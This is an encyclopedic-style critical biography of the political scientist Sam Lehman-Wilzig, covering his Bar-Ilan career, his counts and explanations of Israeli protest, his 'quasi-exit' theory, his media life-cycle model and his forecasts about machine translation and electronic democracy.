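# Sam Lehman-Wilzig, political scientist, communications scholar and futurist

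## Education and academic career

Sam Lehman-Wilzig, born in New York in 1949, is a political scientist and communications scholar who taught at Bar-Ilan University, near Tel Aviv, from 1977 to 2017. Most of his scholarly work was about protest in Israel and, later, the media. He has a place in the history of thought about artificial intelligence mainly because of one article, "Frankenstein Unbound: Toward a Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence", published in the journal *Futures* in December 1981, decades before legislatures took up the question.

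Most of the information about Lehman-Wilzig's career comes from his own *Curriculum Vitae* and the autobiographical essays he posted on his website as *Profiles*. Other sources support parts of his account. SUNY Press, which published his 1992 book *Wildfire*, describes him as a senior lecturer in Political Studies at Bar-Ilan and chairman of its Institute for Journalism and Public Communications. A short biography from the Lookstein Center, a centre for Jewish education, matches his account of his doctorate, his university and his term as head of the Israel Political Science Association. Authors usually supply such notes themselves, so these are weaker confirmation than a university's records would be, though the SUNY Press note appears to date from the years when he held the posts.

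### From City College to Bar-Ilan

Lehman-Wilzig earned a B.A. in political science at the City College of New York in 1971, then studied government at Harvard. Harvard expected doctoral students to master four fields and defend them in a two-hour oral examination before four specialists. He chose public and constitutional law, modern political philosophy, Middle East politics and modern Jewish history. He was also a teaching fellow from 1973 to 1976 and assisted in a course taught by the political sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset.

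He completed his Ph.D. in 1976 under Samuel Huntington, who was already one of the best-known political scientists in the United States. He gives neither the title nor the subject of his dissertation in his CV or profile. His earliest articles are about Zvi Hirsch Kalischer, a rabbi who argued for Jewish settlement in Palestine before the term "Zionism" existed (1976), and the Rothschild banking house as a forerunner of the transnational organisation (1978). The dissertation may therefore have been on Jewish political history, but this is only a guess.

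Of his teachers, who included Huntington and Lipset, Lehman-Wilzig credits Daniel Bell, the sociologist of "post-industrial society", with the greatest influence on his later work. Bell's course "Social Forecasting" persuaded him, he writes, that research on the future could be respectable academic work. This field, known as futures studies, examines possible and probable futures and how to prepare for them. Its practitioners project trends, build scenarios and gather expert judgments, and they usually offer several conditional outcomes rather than a single prediction.

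Lehman-Wilzig began writing about the future early in his career. In the second refereed article in his list of *Publications*, from winter 1977, he treats the science fiction of Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke as a form of prediction. Five of the first seven conference papers in his CV, all seven from 1979 to 1982, concern computers or the future of cities and politics. He gave two of those five at meetings of the World Futures Studies Federation in Stockholm and the World Future Society in Washington. His CV then lists no conference papers on the subject for ten years. On a separate page, *Future Technology & Society*, he groups only four publications, dated from 1977 to 2000. Futures work was therefore a sideline for most of his career, and he calls his interest in futurism and technology "extra-curricular".

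Between Harvard and his move to Israel, Lehman-Wilzig spent a year in the office of New York City's Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer. He was "in charge of Higher Education" there according to his profile, but his CV lists the more junior-sounding title "Special Research Assistant on Education". He had already applied to several Israeli universities when he visited Israel in June 1977 as the newly elected president of the North American Aliyah Movement, a volunteer organisation for people thinking of moving there. The Likud party had won its first national election a month earlier, and the new government had just recruited two lecturers from Bar-Ilan's Department of Political Studies. Lehman-Wilzig went to the department unannounced and was hired on the spot after a hurried interview. He taught his first class that autumn, ten days after arriving in Israel.

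### Ranks and posts

Lehman-Wilzig's CV lists all his ranks and offices in order. The right-hand column shows where a source other than his own website supports an entry.

| Years | Rank or post | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–79 | Senior instructor, Bar-Ilan (three-quarters in Political Studies, one quarter in Interdisciplinary Studies) | |
| 1979–85 | Lecturer, Political Studies | |
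| 1985–93 | Senior lecturer, Political Studies | SUNY Press |
| 1991–96 | Chairman, Division of Journalism and Communications Studies | SUNY Press, under a slightly different name |
| 1993–2017 | Associate professor, in Political Studies until 2011 and then in the School of Communication | Lookstein Center, for "professor" only |
| 1997–99 | Chairman, Israel Political Science Association | Lookstein Center |
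| 2002–04 | Vice chairman, Political Studies, in charge of public communications | |
| 2004–07 | Chairman, Political Studies | |
| 2011–14 | Vice chairman, School of Communication | |
| 2014–16 | Chairman, School of Communication | |
| 2023– | Academic head of communications, Peres Academic Center | Unclear |

Lehman-Wilzig was promoted to associate professor, the second-highest rank in the Israeli system, in December 1993, and he lists no promotion to full professor. The promotion followed his two books on protest and its aftermath, published in 1990 and 1992. Thirteen of the 17 refereed articles he lists up to the end of 1993 deal with protest, its roots in Jewish political tradition or the ways Israelis got around the state. So the university promoted him as a political scientist, although he had been running a communications programme for two years.

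Lehman-Wilzig's last term as a chairman, heading the School of Communication, probably ended in 2016. The end date is September 2016 in his CV and 2016 on his home page, but in his profile he writes that he headed the school until he retired in the summer of 2017.

### How communication became a separate school

The Hebrew University's *Historical Background* traces its communication department, the oldest in Israel, to the mid-1960s, when a team under the sociologist Elihu Katz began to study the effects of the Israeli media and to train researchers. By Lehman-Wilzig's account, Bar-Ilan took up the subject in the early 1980s with a postgraduate certificate programme in journalism and mass communication, for people who wanted to work in the field. The programme ran into trouble, and in 1991 the university asked him to take it over.

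He says that at that point he had a little background and a great deal to learn. His protest research had led him to study the press, and he had written an article or two on what people would later call new media, but he had to teach himself the standard works of the discipline. This account is fair but omits that, according to his CV, he had taught in the division as a half-time adjunct since 1981, so he already knew the programme. His publications support the rest of his account. Apart from a 1989 article on protest, television and newspapers, his first refereed article on the media dates from 1997, a year after he finished running the division.

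In 1994 he wrote a Hebrew handbook on journalism, advertising and public relations. He calls it the first Hebrew media textbook to cover public relations and advertising as well as the press, radio and television. Half of the book was theory, and the other half applied it to long hypothetical cases. He also reports that enrolment in the certificate programme more than tripled during his five years in charge, but he is the only source for this figure.

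In 1994 Bar-Ilan began to teach communications as an academic discipline as well as professional training, opening a B.A. programme in public communications within Lehman-Wilzig's department, Political Studies. As head of the certificate programme, he was the obvious person to help start it. After 1996 he worked on extending it to the M.A. and then the Ph.D. He was its titular head from 1998 to 2002 and ran it as vice chairman of the department for the next two years. He then chaired the whole department, covering both political science and communications, during deep cuts to Israeli university budgets.

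The University of Haifa, in *The Department of Communication*, dates its department to 1994, and Tel Aviv University dates its own to 1995. Bar-Ilan began teaching communication as a first degree at about the same time, but kept it within political science for much longer. Lehman-Wilzig credits the separation to Eytan Gilboa, a scholar of international communication who took over from him after 2007. Lehman-Wilzig's CV suggests that it happened in 2011, when his own appointment moved from Political Studies to the School of Communication.

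Bar-Ilan's own pages are consistent with this account where they overlap. *More about the School* lists Gilboa as director of a school with B.A., M.A. and Ph.D. programmes, five research centres and a professional training department, so the school still included practical training of the kind the 1980s certificate offered. The evidence for Lehman-Wilzig's part in the earlier stages is mainly his own, but his list of supervised students makes it credible. He supervised 61 completed master's theses, all but three of them from 1997 or later, and 19 of his 20 doctoral students finished in 2001 or later. Those numbers are what one would expect of the most senior lecturer in a fast-growing programme with few other research supervisors. Nava Cohen-Avigdor wrote both her M.A. thesis (1998) and her doctorate (2005) with him, and became his co-author on the life cycle of a medium, the best known of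 his media models.

Lehman-Wilzig taught a fully online course from 2002 until he retired. As department chairman, he turned the seven prerequisite courses for M.A. students into online summer courses, so that students could finish them before starting the degree instead of during it. In 2004 he created a compulsory workshop for doctoral students on the working life of an academic, covering conference papers, grant proposals, promotion and how to write exam questions. Chaim Noy, who according to Bar-Ilan University now leads the School, took over the workshop from him.

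Outside Bar-Ilan, he chaired the Education Ministry committee that designed a communications curriculum for the state's religious high schools (1996–2000) and advised on its implementation (2002–2005). He also sat on, and once chaired, committees of Israel's Council for Higher Education that reviewed new communications programmes at other colleges.

### *Patuakh* and the broadcasting committee

In 1992, a year after he took over the communications certificate programme, Lehman-Wilzig founded the Hebrew journal *Patuakh*, serving as editor-in-chief until 2003. Its full title translates as "Journal of Politics, Communications, and Society", and the Hebrew initials of the last four words spell *patuakh*, which means "open".

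The journal seems to have come out irregularly. In *Political Communications; New Media*, his list of writings in that field, he cites volume 5 for 2003, which would make about five volumes in twelve years. That volume contained the fifty-page first version of his life-cycle article with Cohen-Avigdor. Because he edited the journal, publication there was not a very independent test of the article. The English version, however, appeared in December 2004 in *New Media & Society*, an international refereed journal with which he had no editorial connection until he joined its board in 2015.

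Near the end of his time at Bar-Ilan, Lehman-Wilzig had his one listed role in national media policy, on a public committee on the future regulation of commercial television delivered over the internet and mobile broadband. The communications minister, Gilad Erdan, announced the committee in February 2014. According to law.co.il's *committee to review regs of tv content over internet* (2014), it was to propose a model for supervising such broadcasts and consider related matters, including broadcasters' duty to invest in original productions. Its chairman was Amit Schejter of Ben-Gurion University, with whom Lehman-Wilzig had written a survey of Israel's media twenty years before.

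Lehman-Wilzig says he was a member of the committee from February to December 2014, and he describes its task more broadly, as re-evaluating all commercial radio and television in light of the new media. The committee's remit may have grown as it worked, or he may have described it too broadly. A mid-August newspaper report in Globes, *Erdan plans closing Communications Ministry* (2014), refers to what is almost certainly the same committee. By then the committee had met for nearly six months, was at an interim stage and was still asking the public for answers to open questions. According to Lehman-Wilzig, changes of minister and an election then delayed the recommendations until June 2015.

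By February 2016 the ministry had another committee working on the regulation of commercial broadcasting, led by the ministry's director-general, Shlomo Filber. Shwartz Altshuler and Man (2016), writing for the Israel Democracy Institute and a consumer movement, sent it comments on its interim recommendations. Lehman-Wilzig does not claim that the 2014 committee's work led to any particular rule, and his membership of it is better evidence of his standing in the field than of influence on the law.

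### Retirement and the Peres Academic Center

His appointment at Bar-Ilan ended in the summer of 2017, when he was 68, because of the university's age limit. He continued to publish, often with former doctoral students, and began freelancing as an editor and translator of academic books and articles. Since October 2020 he has written a weekly column for the *Times of Israel* website, where much of his recent commentary on AI has appeared.

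In October 2023, Lehman-Wilzig became academic head of a new communications department at the Peres Academic Center in Rehovot, according to his CV and home page. He lists two courses there, one on creative thinking in communication and one on the history of communications. The college's description of the degree also emphasizes the tools of creative thinking.

He may no longer hold the post. His home page still listed him in it as of July 2026, but the programme page of the Peres Academic Center, as of March 2026, did not mention him and showed a photograph of Tali Teeni-Harari beside the title "Head of the Communications Program". She is a former doctoral student of his and wrote two articles on advertising and young people with him, published in 2007 and 2009, so a handover to her would be unsurprising. However, the photograph's Hebrew label describes her as head of the college's master's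 programme in business administration, so she may run both programmes, or one of the descriptions may be out of date. "Academic head" and "head of the program" may also be separate jobs. The college's page is better evidence than his own of who runs the degree now, and it suggests that Teeni-Harari does.

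## Counting and explaining protest in Israel

The two books that preceded Lehman-Wilzig's promotion grew out of a count of public protests reported in a newspaper. With a grant from Israel's National Council for Research and Development, he went through thirty years of the *Jerusalem Post*, an English-language daily, and recorded demonstrations, strikes aimed at government policy, sit-ins, hunger strikes and building occupations. He published the method and the figures for 1950 to 1979 in The Jewish Journal of Sociology (1982). His main book on the subject, *Stiff-Necked People, Bottle-Necked System* (1990), covers 1949 to 1986 and adds profiles of the protesters and an estimate of how often they succeeded.

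### The count

Lehman-Wilzig included only events with at least ten adults. He reasoned that smaller gatherings have little public effect and that newspapers often ignore them; ten is also the quorum for communal prayer in Judaism. He excluded election rallies, petitions and telephone campaigns, as well as strikes over pay unless the strikers were clearly targeting government economic policy. He counted protests by Arabs inside Israel's pre-1967 borders and by Jewish settlers in the occupied territories, but not by Palestinians in those territories or in East Jerusalem. He coded each event for place, target, size, duration, violence, organiser and issue.

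| Decade | Protests per year | Against central government | Against local authorities | In the three largest cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 40.0 | 40.0% | 50.8% | 70.8% |
| 1960s | 43.1 | 52.9% | 30.8% | 68.2% |
| 1970s | 126.8 | 58.3% | 31.2% | 71.3% |

The average number of protests per year almost tripled in the 1970s, with 241 in 1979. The number had been roughly level over the two earlier decades while Israel's Jewish population more than doubled between 1950 and 1965, so protests per head fell before they rose. The big cities kept their share of protests even though their share of the Jewish population dropped from half to under a quarter. Lehman-Wilzig concluded that protesters travelled to where officials and reporters would notice them.

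He checked the *Post* against random issues of the Hebrew daily *Ha'aretz* and found virtually no difference. This is good evidence that the two national newspapers agreed on what was news, but not that they reported every protest. Both wrote for mainly Jewish readers, and a comparison with the Arabic press would have been a harder test. The papers also seldom gave protesters' ethnic origin, so he could only guess that a sizeable share were Jews from Arab countries.

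Israeli television began broadcasting in 1968, which complicates the count further. Formal organisations led 17 per cent of the rural protests in the file before then and almost half afterwards. Lehman-Wilzig inferred that nationalist groups in particular had begun to stage protests in remote places for the cameras. The number of protests fell steeply during a later strike at Israeli television and rose sharply once it ended. If organisers time their events for coverage, part of the growth in the 1970s reflects a new opportunity for publicity and not only more discontent.

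By the 1970s only about one protest in ten involved any violence. Lehman-Wilzig's list of his work in this field, *Israeli Politics; Protest Activity*, includes two 1983 studies of how the police responded. One, whose title refers to "successful protest control", uses police files to document licensing, intelligence and conduct at the scene. The other, written with Giora Goldberg, examines police reactions to religious protest over the same thirty years. Zulat's more recent assessment, *The Legal Infrastructure for the Supression of Protests in Israel* (2024), is much harsher, describing vague protection for the right to demonstrate alongside "draconian" police powers. The low rate of violence in press reports is not enough to establish which view is right, because it doesn't show how many people the licensing rules deterred from protesting.

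### A stiff-necked people and a bottle-necked system

The title of Lehman-Wilzig's 1990 book summarizes his explanation. "Stiff-necked people" is what God calls the Israelites in Exodus, and he uses the phrase for a Jewish political culture inclined to oppose authority. He also wrote a 1991 article on "oppositionism" in the Jewish political tradition, which his *Publications* lists under the Hebrew form of the phrase. The "bottle-necked system" is the Israeli state. Israelis vote for national party lists, with the whole country as one district, so no member of parliament represents a particular town. The parties had also grown rigid. In his account, citizens who cannot get a hearing through a representative protest in the streets.

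A poll he commissioned in December 1981 gives the second idea some support. Respondents could choose up to three of six explanations for the high level of protest. The most popular, chosen by 49.7 per cent, was that there were not enough other ways to express oneself to the authorities; 42.2 per cent said protest was one of the few ways of achieving anything. These figures are less impressive than they look, because respondents chose two and a quarter answers on average. At that rate, an answer with no special appeal would have attracted about 37 per cent.

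He devised a more inventive test by comparing protest against central and local government. In the 1960s and 1970s, towns gained independent local parties and more leaders from immigrant communities, and from 1978 voters elected mayors directly. Central government changed much less. If blocked channels cause protest, protest should have shifted towards central government, and it did. In the smaller towns the population grew more than sixfold between 1950 and 1978, while protests against local authorities only doubled, from 59 in the 1950s to 117 in the 1970s.

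The timing fits less well, because the whole fall in the local share came between the 1950s and the 1960s, when the reforms had barely begun. In the 1970s, as the reforms gathered force, protests against local authorities tripled from 13.3 to 39.5 a year. In a note to The Jewish Journal of Sociology article, Lehman-Wilzig offers a rival explanation, that many immigrants of the 1950s took local officials to be "the government" and learned only later where power lay. That would produce the same early shift even if local government had not improved.

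This test also treats a lack of protest as a sign that people are satisfied, but his own figures for Arab citizens cast doubt on that. He counted 27 Arab protests between 1950 and the mid-1960s, 23 in the ten years from 1966, and 49 in the four years from 1976 to 1979. Arab citizens lived under military rule in the quiet early years, so the lack of protest then is weak evidence that they were satisfied. He returned to the subject in a 1993 article, "Copying the Master? Patterns of Israeli-Arab Protest, 1950–1990", whose title echoes his earlier claim that Arab citizens had begun to mimic Jewish protesters. Imitation might explain their methods, but the end of military rule and the growing expropriation of Arab land, both of which he mentions, better explain the timing of their protests.

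Sherry Lowrance, in *Identity, Grievances, and Political Action*, adds identity as a cause, which neither half of his explanation includes. She argues that Arab citizens who see themselves as more "Israeli" are less likely to protest, even when they have serious grievances. Two people facing the same blocked channel may therefore behave differently.

### Constant causes and changing numbers

More generally, neither a centuries-old tradition nor an electoral system from the first years of the state can by itself explain why protest almost tripled from one decade to the next. Lehman-Wilzig recognized this and attributed the rise in the 1970s to things that had changed: inflation, a sense of relative deprivation, the collapse of the national consensus on security, and television. In a 1985 article, he and Meir Unger examined the economic and political determinants of the frequency and size of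 protests.

The decade figures suggest that openly economic protest contributed little to the rise. Its share of all events fell from 37.8 per cent in the 1950s to 14.0 per cent in the 1970s. The number of economic protests rose from roughly 15 a year to 18, while the annual total rose by 87. Inflation may still have fed protests about housing or education, which Lehman-Wilzig coded as social, so the figures are better evidence of what protesters demanded than of what drove them.

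The cultural half of the explanation has further problems. Lehman-Wilzig cites a 1950 poll in which only 37 per cent of the public supported protest over unemployment and 56 per cent opposed it. Recent immigrants were the only group with a majority in favour. One would expect a people with a deep habit of opposition to be more tolerant of protest. Benyamin Neuberger, in *Does Israel Have a Liberal Democratic Tradition?*, traces Israeli democracy partly to diaspora self-government and religious opposition to arbitrary rule, but traces authoritarian tendencies to Orthodoxy's belief in a higher law. We cannot predict from such a mixed tradition which strand people will follow in a given year.

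I would expect the two-part explanation to do better at explaining why Israelis protest more than other nations.

Even there, the size of the difference is uncertain. *Loyalty, Voice, and Quasi-Exit* (Lehman-Wilzig, 1991) cites the book for a "world record" 21.5 per cent of adults who had taken part in at least one protest by 1981. His column *Israel: The Hidden Success of Protest* (Lehman-Wilzig, 2023) gives 11 per cent from the same research, compared with 6 to 8 per cent in the United States and Europe. The two Israeli figures may measure different things, such as ever having protested and having done so recently, but he does not reconcile them.

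### Whether protest works

If the channels are blocked, protest should often fail too. Lehman-Wilzig took up the question in a 1989 Hebrew article, "Israeli Protest: Is It Successful?", and in the book he put the success rate of the largest and most persistent groups at 38 per cent.

Gadi Wolfsfeld, a scholar of political communication, came to a different conclusion in *The Politics of Provocation* (1989). He surveyed the leaders and participants of protest groups, whereas Lehman-Wilzig scored the outcomes of protest events. Lehman-Wilzig objected that activists are probably not the most objective judges of their own success. The objection is fair, but activists also know about partial gains and private concessions that newspapers never report. Lehman-Wilzig also conceded that William Gamson and Jack Goldstone, who scored outcomes in the United States much as he did, found far higher success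 rates. He took this as a sign that the Israeli system is less responsive, but different rules for what counts as success could also explain the gap.

In the 2023 column, Lehman-Wilzig argues that success can take years to appear, which makes the 38 per cent harder to interpret. The Black Panthers, young Jews from Arab countries who rioted against discrimination in 1971, seemed to have failed within two years, yet welfare spending rose significantly during the decade. The tent protests of 2011 against the cost of living seemed to fade, but a government commission followed, and then deregulation. Scoring a protest too early would miss such results, but waiting longer makes it harder to separate the protest's effect from that of other events.

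### Leaving the service but not the country

Lehman-Wilzig drew the argument of his next book, *Wildfire* (1992), from the low success rate. *Wildfire* describes Israelis who had given up on both official services and protest and built their own alternative systems, and the 1991 article supplies the theory.

Lehman-Wilzig started from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which the economist Albert Hirschman deals with people's responses to a firm or state in decline. They can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and loyalty makes them more willing to stay and complain. For citizens, Lehman-Wilzig took active exit to mean emigration or revolution. He thought most Jewish Israelis would consider neither, because they believed in living in a Jewish state and because a revolution might destroy a country with hostile neighbours. The remaining option was "quasi-exit", in which they stayed in the country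 but stopped relying on state services. This required a state that could not or would not meet demand, and a public with enough money and education to organise a substitute.

Medicine is an example of how this worked. In the mid-1980s, 37,000 people were waiting for operations in government hospitals, and patients who needed open-heart surgery regularly waited six months to two years, even though Israel had almost 50 per cent more doctors per head than was normal in richer Western countries. Most patients could choose neither their doctor nor their hospital. Under what Israelis called "black medicine", a patient could cut the wait to a few weeks by paying a large fee to see the head of a hospital department at a private after-hours clinic. A further payment secured the most experienced surgeon instead of whoever was on the rota. Private hospitals and insurance plans grew at the same time,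 and between 1982 and 1986 private hospitalisations rose by 18.1 per cent a year, compared with 2.5 per cent in the public system. By 1991 the government was considering a major overhaul, following the recommendations of a state commission of inquiry.

Israelis went further in broadcasting, where the state had a monopoly and ran a single television channel. At the peak, about 250,000 of the country's million households subscribed to illegal neighbourhood cable stations. After organised crime moved into the business, the government legalised local cable franchises and provided for a second channel. Lehman-Wilzig concluded that alternative systems may change a state more than protest does, because people who bypass the government threaten to make it irrelevant, while protesters still acknowledge its authority by making demands of it.

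Hirschman gives a reason to doubt this. He warned that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that a public service may then decline unchallenged because its most effective critics have gone. Lehman-Wilzig replies that people who pay privately still pay taxes and suffer from bad public services, so they keep an interest in reform. Neither argument settles the medical case. "Black medicine" also looks more like a way to buy a better place in the public system's queue, presumably at the expense of patients who could not pay, than like competition with that system.

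His evidence that alternative systems are more powerful than protest is weaker than his evidence on protest itself. He scored both failed and successful protests, but he chose his alternative systems as illustrations, and most of them ended in a government concession. Marriage, which is on his own list, is a counterexample. Couples whom the Orthodox rabbinate would not marry flew to Cyprus, and the state recognised their marriages but left the rabbinate in charge at home, so quasi-exit relieved the pressure for reform. He did call for tests in other countries, and in 1994 he and Gila Kurtz published a study of how the public viewed and used alternative systems.

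Other scholars have found the concept useful. Mizrahi and Meydani (2003), in *Political Participation through the Judicial System*, treat quasi-exit as typical of Israeli political culture and link it to the Supreme Court's political role. This stretches the concept, since someone who petitions a court is using an official channel rather than abandoning one.

### Later waves of protest

Research on later protests has mostly looked for causes that vary between groups, places and periods. *The political economy of Israel's 'social justice' protests* attributes the 2011 movement, which arose outside an economic crisis, to the shrinking life chances of young adults as the economy liberalised. This accounts for who protested and roughly when, which an ancient tradition cannot do. In *Drivers of COVID-19 protest across localities in Israel*, Schlager, Donnay and colleagues return to counting events,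 using machine learning to analyse what drove 1,922 protests in 189 localities. By comparing places within one country, they can look for local causes while the national culture and electoral system stay the same.

Protest is difficult to forecast even when the conditions for it are visible. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Is Israel's Social Protest Movement About to Emerge?* (2020) described a country with eroding trust in its leaders, a suffering economy and a surging epidemic, and judged it "ripe to revolt" but unlikely to do so. Less than three years later, huge crowds demonstrated every week against the government's plan to weaken the courts.

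Lehman-Wilzig wrote his 2023 column three months into those demonstrations. Citing the institute's polls, he reported that protest participation had roughly doubled since his original research. He expected the movement to moderate the plan but not bring down the government. He thought it might most influence police officers and civil servants, who would feel supported if they had to choose between the cabinet and the Supreme Court. He was more hopeful about protest in the column than in *Wildfire*, where he wrote that Israelis had turned to alternative systems because protest had failed.

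## Models and forecasts of new media

After studying protest by counting events, Lehman-Wilzig turned to the media and began describing how technologies rise and decline. "The Natural Life Cycle of New Media Evolution", his 2004 article with Cohen-Avigdor, presents a general model of a communication medium's life from invention to end, focusing mainly on the competition between established and new media.

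### The life cycle of a medium

The model has six stages: birth, penetration, growth, maturity, self-defence, and finally adaptation, convergence or obsolescence. At birth the technology exists, but nobody has settled what it is for. Penetration is its entry into the market, and growth follows if enough people find a use for it. A mature medium has a stable audience and a recognised function. Self-defence begins when a newer medium starts to take its audience. The old medium may then adapt by finding a different function or audience. In convergence, it can no longer survive alone, but its function continues inside the newer medium. If it neither adapts nor converges, it becomes obsolete.

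Lehman-Wilzig and Cohen-Avigdor's model resembles the product life cycle in marketing textbooks, which consists of introduction, growth, maturity and decline, but it adds the old medium's resistance. Decline isn't automatic in their model, and the outcome depends partly on how the people who run the old medium respond.

The printed newspaper has gone through every stage. It was born in the early seventeenth century, when printers in German-speaking cities began to sell weekly news sheets, using printing technology that was about 150 years old. Penetration was slow because papers were expensive and many people could not read. Growth came in the nineteenth century with steam presses, cheap paper and advertising. By the early twentieth century, the daily paper was a mature medium and the normal source of news in rich countries.

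Radio and then television forced newspapers to defend themselves with more analysis, features and pictures. Lehman-Wilzig supervised a master's thesis on one such defence, which Michal Seletzki completed in 1998. She examined how Israel's national dailies changed their design, content and marketing between 1989 and 1994 in response to multi-channel television, and her title refers to their "success in avoiding a drop in readership". The internet was a greater threat because it carries text, which had been the newspaper's own strength, and it took classified advertising as well as readers. Many papers now produce news mainly for a website and an app, which is convergence. Some keep a print edition for a smaller and older public, which is closer to adaptation, and others have closed.

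This case also exposes some weaknesses in the model. Newspapers entered self-defence at least three times and recovered something like maturity after the first two, so the stages can repeat. All three endings, adaptation, convergence and obsolescence, have also happened at once, because "the newspaper" can mean the paper object, the daily edition or the organisation that produces it. A more serious problem is that these endings together cover almost anything that could happen to an old medium, so no outcome would count against the model unless it also predicted which ending to expect, and when.

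Lehman-Wilzig titled his 2007 Hebrew chapter on online journalism "The End of the Traditional Printed Newspaper". Printed newspapers are still on sale nearly twenty years later, though far fewer people buy them.

Cohen-Avigdor applied the model to women's magazines in her doctorate, placing internet magazines in the penetration and growth stages and printed magazines in the self-defence stage. In 2008 she and Lehman-Wilzig published a taxonomy for judging how well internet magazines use the internet's unique capabilities. Such a measure could make it less subjective to decide which stage a medium has reached, since a new medium that still mostly copies its predecessor is presumably at an early stage.

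Scholars of media ecology, who study media as an environment in which each medium affects the others, still use biological terms such as emergence, adaptation, survival and extinction. Some of them object that a single sequence of stages, or a family tree of media, is too simple to describe how media interact. One complication is imitation, as when early news websites looked like printed pages and printed papers later adopted the short items and dense graphics of websites.

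### Forecasting the end of the language barrier

Lehman-Wilzig made his most detailed forecast before the life-cycle article appeared. In *The Tower of Babel vs the power of babble* (2000), he expected "synchronous, automated translation systems", or SATS, to change communications as profoundly as the invention of print. People would each use their own language, and machines would translate speech and text almost instantly. He wrote a popular version for the magazine *The Futurist* in 2001 and returned to the subject in a 2018 handbook chapter, whose title again refers to "paradoxical outcomes".

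Paradoxically, Lehman-Wilzig expected languages to grow further apart while the people who speak them grew closer. If machines could translate anything, small language communities would have less reason to give up their own languages for English, but they would also have access to what everyone else writes and says. He concluded that this access would have the stronger effect, leading to more integration among the world's peoples, more international peace and more agreement on norms and values.

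Svoboda's *No Linguistic Borders Ahead* (2017) compared several of the predictions with the devices available in 2016. The table extends the comparison by a decade.

| Prediction, 2000–01 | Position in 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| The first primitive systems will exist by 2015 | Correct |
| Eyeglasses will have translation built in | Correct, for a limited number of languages |
| The translation profession will virtually disappear | Wrong so far, though much routine work has changed |
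| People will stop learning foreign languages, and languages will borrow less from each other | Unproven; English is still in demand |
| Immigrants will keep their own languages, and local xenophobia will grow | Hostility to immigrants is widespread, but there is no good evidence that translation caused it |
| Languages will diverge, but peace and shared values will increase | No sign of the peace |

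Lehman-Wilzig's predictions about devices were his most accurate. Svoboda, a translation scholar at Charles University in Prague, calls the 2015 date "remarkably accurate", citing phone apps and a translating earpiece that Waverly Labs introduced in 2016. However, Svoboda relied on the companies' promotional material and warned that many of the products had significant flaws. "Primitive" is also an easy standard to meet. The abstract of the 2000 article already describes the "recent advent" of such systems on the internet, so in one sense the prediction was true when Lehman-Wilzig made it. He was still right about the direction of the technology. In 2025 Apple added live translation to its earphones, and Meta's smart glasses were translating conversations in several languages.

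The forecast about translators was bolder. Svoboda disagreed with it, expecting machines to take over the work of non-professional translators first, while specialists in fields such as law, medicine and literature would remain in demand. He cites David Katan's survey of 432 translators and interpreters, in which 51 per cent did not know whether there would be more or fewer jobs by 2025 and 30 per cent were convinced that jobs would be lost. Human interpreters still work in courts, hospitals and asylum hearings, where a mistake can do great harm and someone has to answer for it. A lot of other translation now consists of correcting a machine's draft. Lehman-Wilzig foresaw the pressure on the profession but overestimated how completely machines would replace human translators.

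His forecast about language learning depends on why people learn languages. If they mainly want information, good machine translation removes the reason to learn. Lawrence Summers, the economist and former president of Harvard, made a similar argument, and according to *How English's Global Dominance Fails Us* later events proved him "dead wrong". English remains the favoured common language in many parts of the world. This is a problem for Lehman-Wilzig's forecast too, because one would expect automatic translation to weaken demand for a common language early on. It may be too early to tell, since live speech translation has only recently become a mass product and schools change their curricula slowly.

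Lehman-Wilzig thought that cultural knowledge would still be necessary despite translation. He argued in 2000 that the deepest meanings in a language are inseparable from the culture it comes from, and suggested that schools might teach more "inter-cultural" studies to make up for the loss of language lessons. Svoboda adopted this proposal. He also worried that languages would develop less freely, a problem Lehman-Wilzig had touched on. Systems that learn from existing text may favour the most common words and phrases, and people who read their output every day may begin to write in the same way.

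The prediction of peace has the weakest support. It assumes that misunderstanding is an important cause of conflict and that translation reduces misunderstanding. Most Ukrainians understand Russian, but this did not prevent Russia's invasion in 2022. Better understanding can also show people how deeply they disagree. The linguist Philip Seargant argues that live speech translation may tear societies apart. Lehman-Wilzig's own prediction about xenophobia also suggests that translation could worsen relations within countries, since immigrants who never need the local language may seem more foreign to their neighbours. He could consistently expect relations to improve between states and worsen between neighbours, but the overall effect on peace would then be much harder to predict.

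Only the 2015 prediction had a date, so most of the others can't yet be proved wrong. Some could hardly be proved wrong at all, such as his statement in the 2001 article that automated translation could "either unite world ideology and values or create further diversity". Allowing for opposite outcomes is normal in futures studies, but the predictions that committed him to one outcome deserve more credit.

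The forecasts don't seem to have reached many people. Bar-Ilan's research database lists nine citations for the 2000 article in Scopus, an index of scholarly literature. *Will technology make language rights obsolete* (2017), on the website Language on the Move, complained that hardly anyone had discussed how automatic translation would affect relations between speakers of different languages, though Lehman-Wilzig had done so in 2000. *The Language Software Revolution* cites his 2001 article but describes SATS as a particular system that "has shown promise", when he had used the name for a whole class of technology.

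### Cities and electronic democracy

Lehman-Wilzig had been asking similar questions since the start of his career. His three-page essay "Will Cities Become Obsolete?" appeared in *Telecommunications Policy* in December 1981, the same month as his article on the legal status of AI. The question makes sense if people live in cities mainly for contact that telecommunications could provide.

The 2020 pandemic severely tested that idea. Millions of office workers worked from home, and many never returned to the office full-time. City centres lost commuters and shops, but the cities survived. The share of the world's population living in urban areas has risen since 1981, from about two-fifths to well over half. Telecommunications can replace an office desk more easily than a hospital, a university or a large choice of employers. It can also make a city more attractive by helping people there find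 each other.

Lehman-Wilzig wrote about politics in two pieces from 1983, an essay called "Teledemocracy from the Top" and a book chapter subtitled "Hyper-Participation in the Post-Industrial Age". In the early 1980s, "teledemocracy" meant using cable television, telephones and computers to consult citizens or let them vote. The titles point to two questions that are still current: whether governments or citizens would control the new channels, and whether there could be too much participation.

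Direct electronic government has not arrived. Estonia lets its citizens vote online in national elections, and about half of voters did so in 2023, but they still elect a parliament. Most democracies do not offer online voting to the general public. Informal participation has grown instead, through petitions, comments and messages to politicians, which are much easier to ignore than votes. By 2004 Lehman-Wilzig was studying online politics in practice, in an article on whether Israeli parties' websites had served public discussion in the 2003 election.

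### Who writes a politician's posts

From 2017, Lehman-Wilzig and his doctoral student Chen Sabag Ben-Porat published a series of studies on who handles the messages Israelis send to members of parliament on Facebook. His protest research had found that Israelis lacked a direct way to reach their representatives, and Facebook seemed to offer one. The communications scholar Azi Lev-On co-wrote two of the studies.

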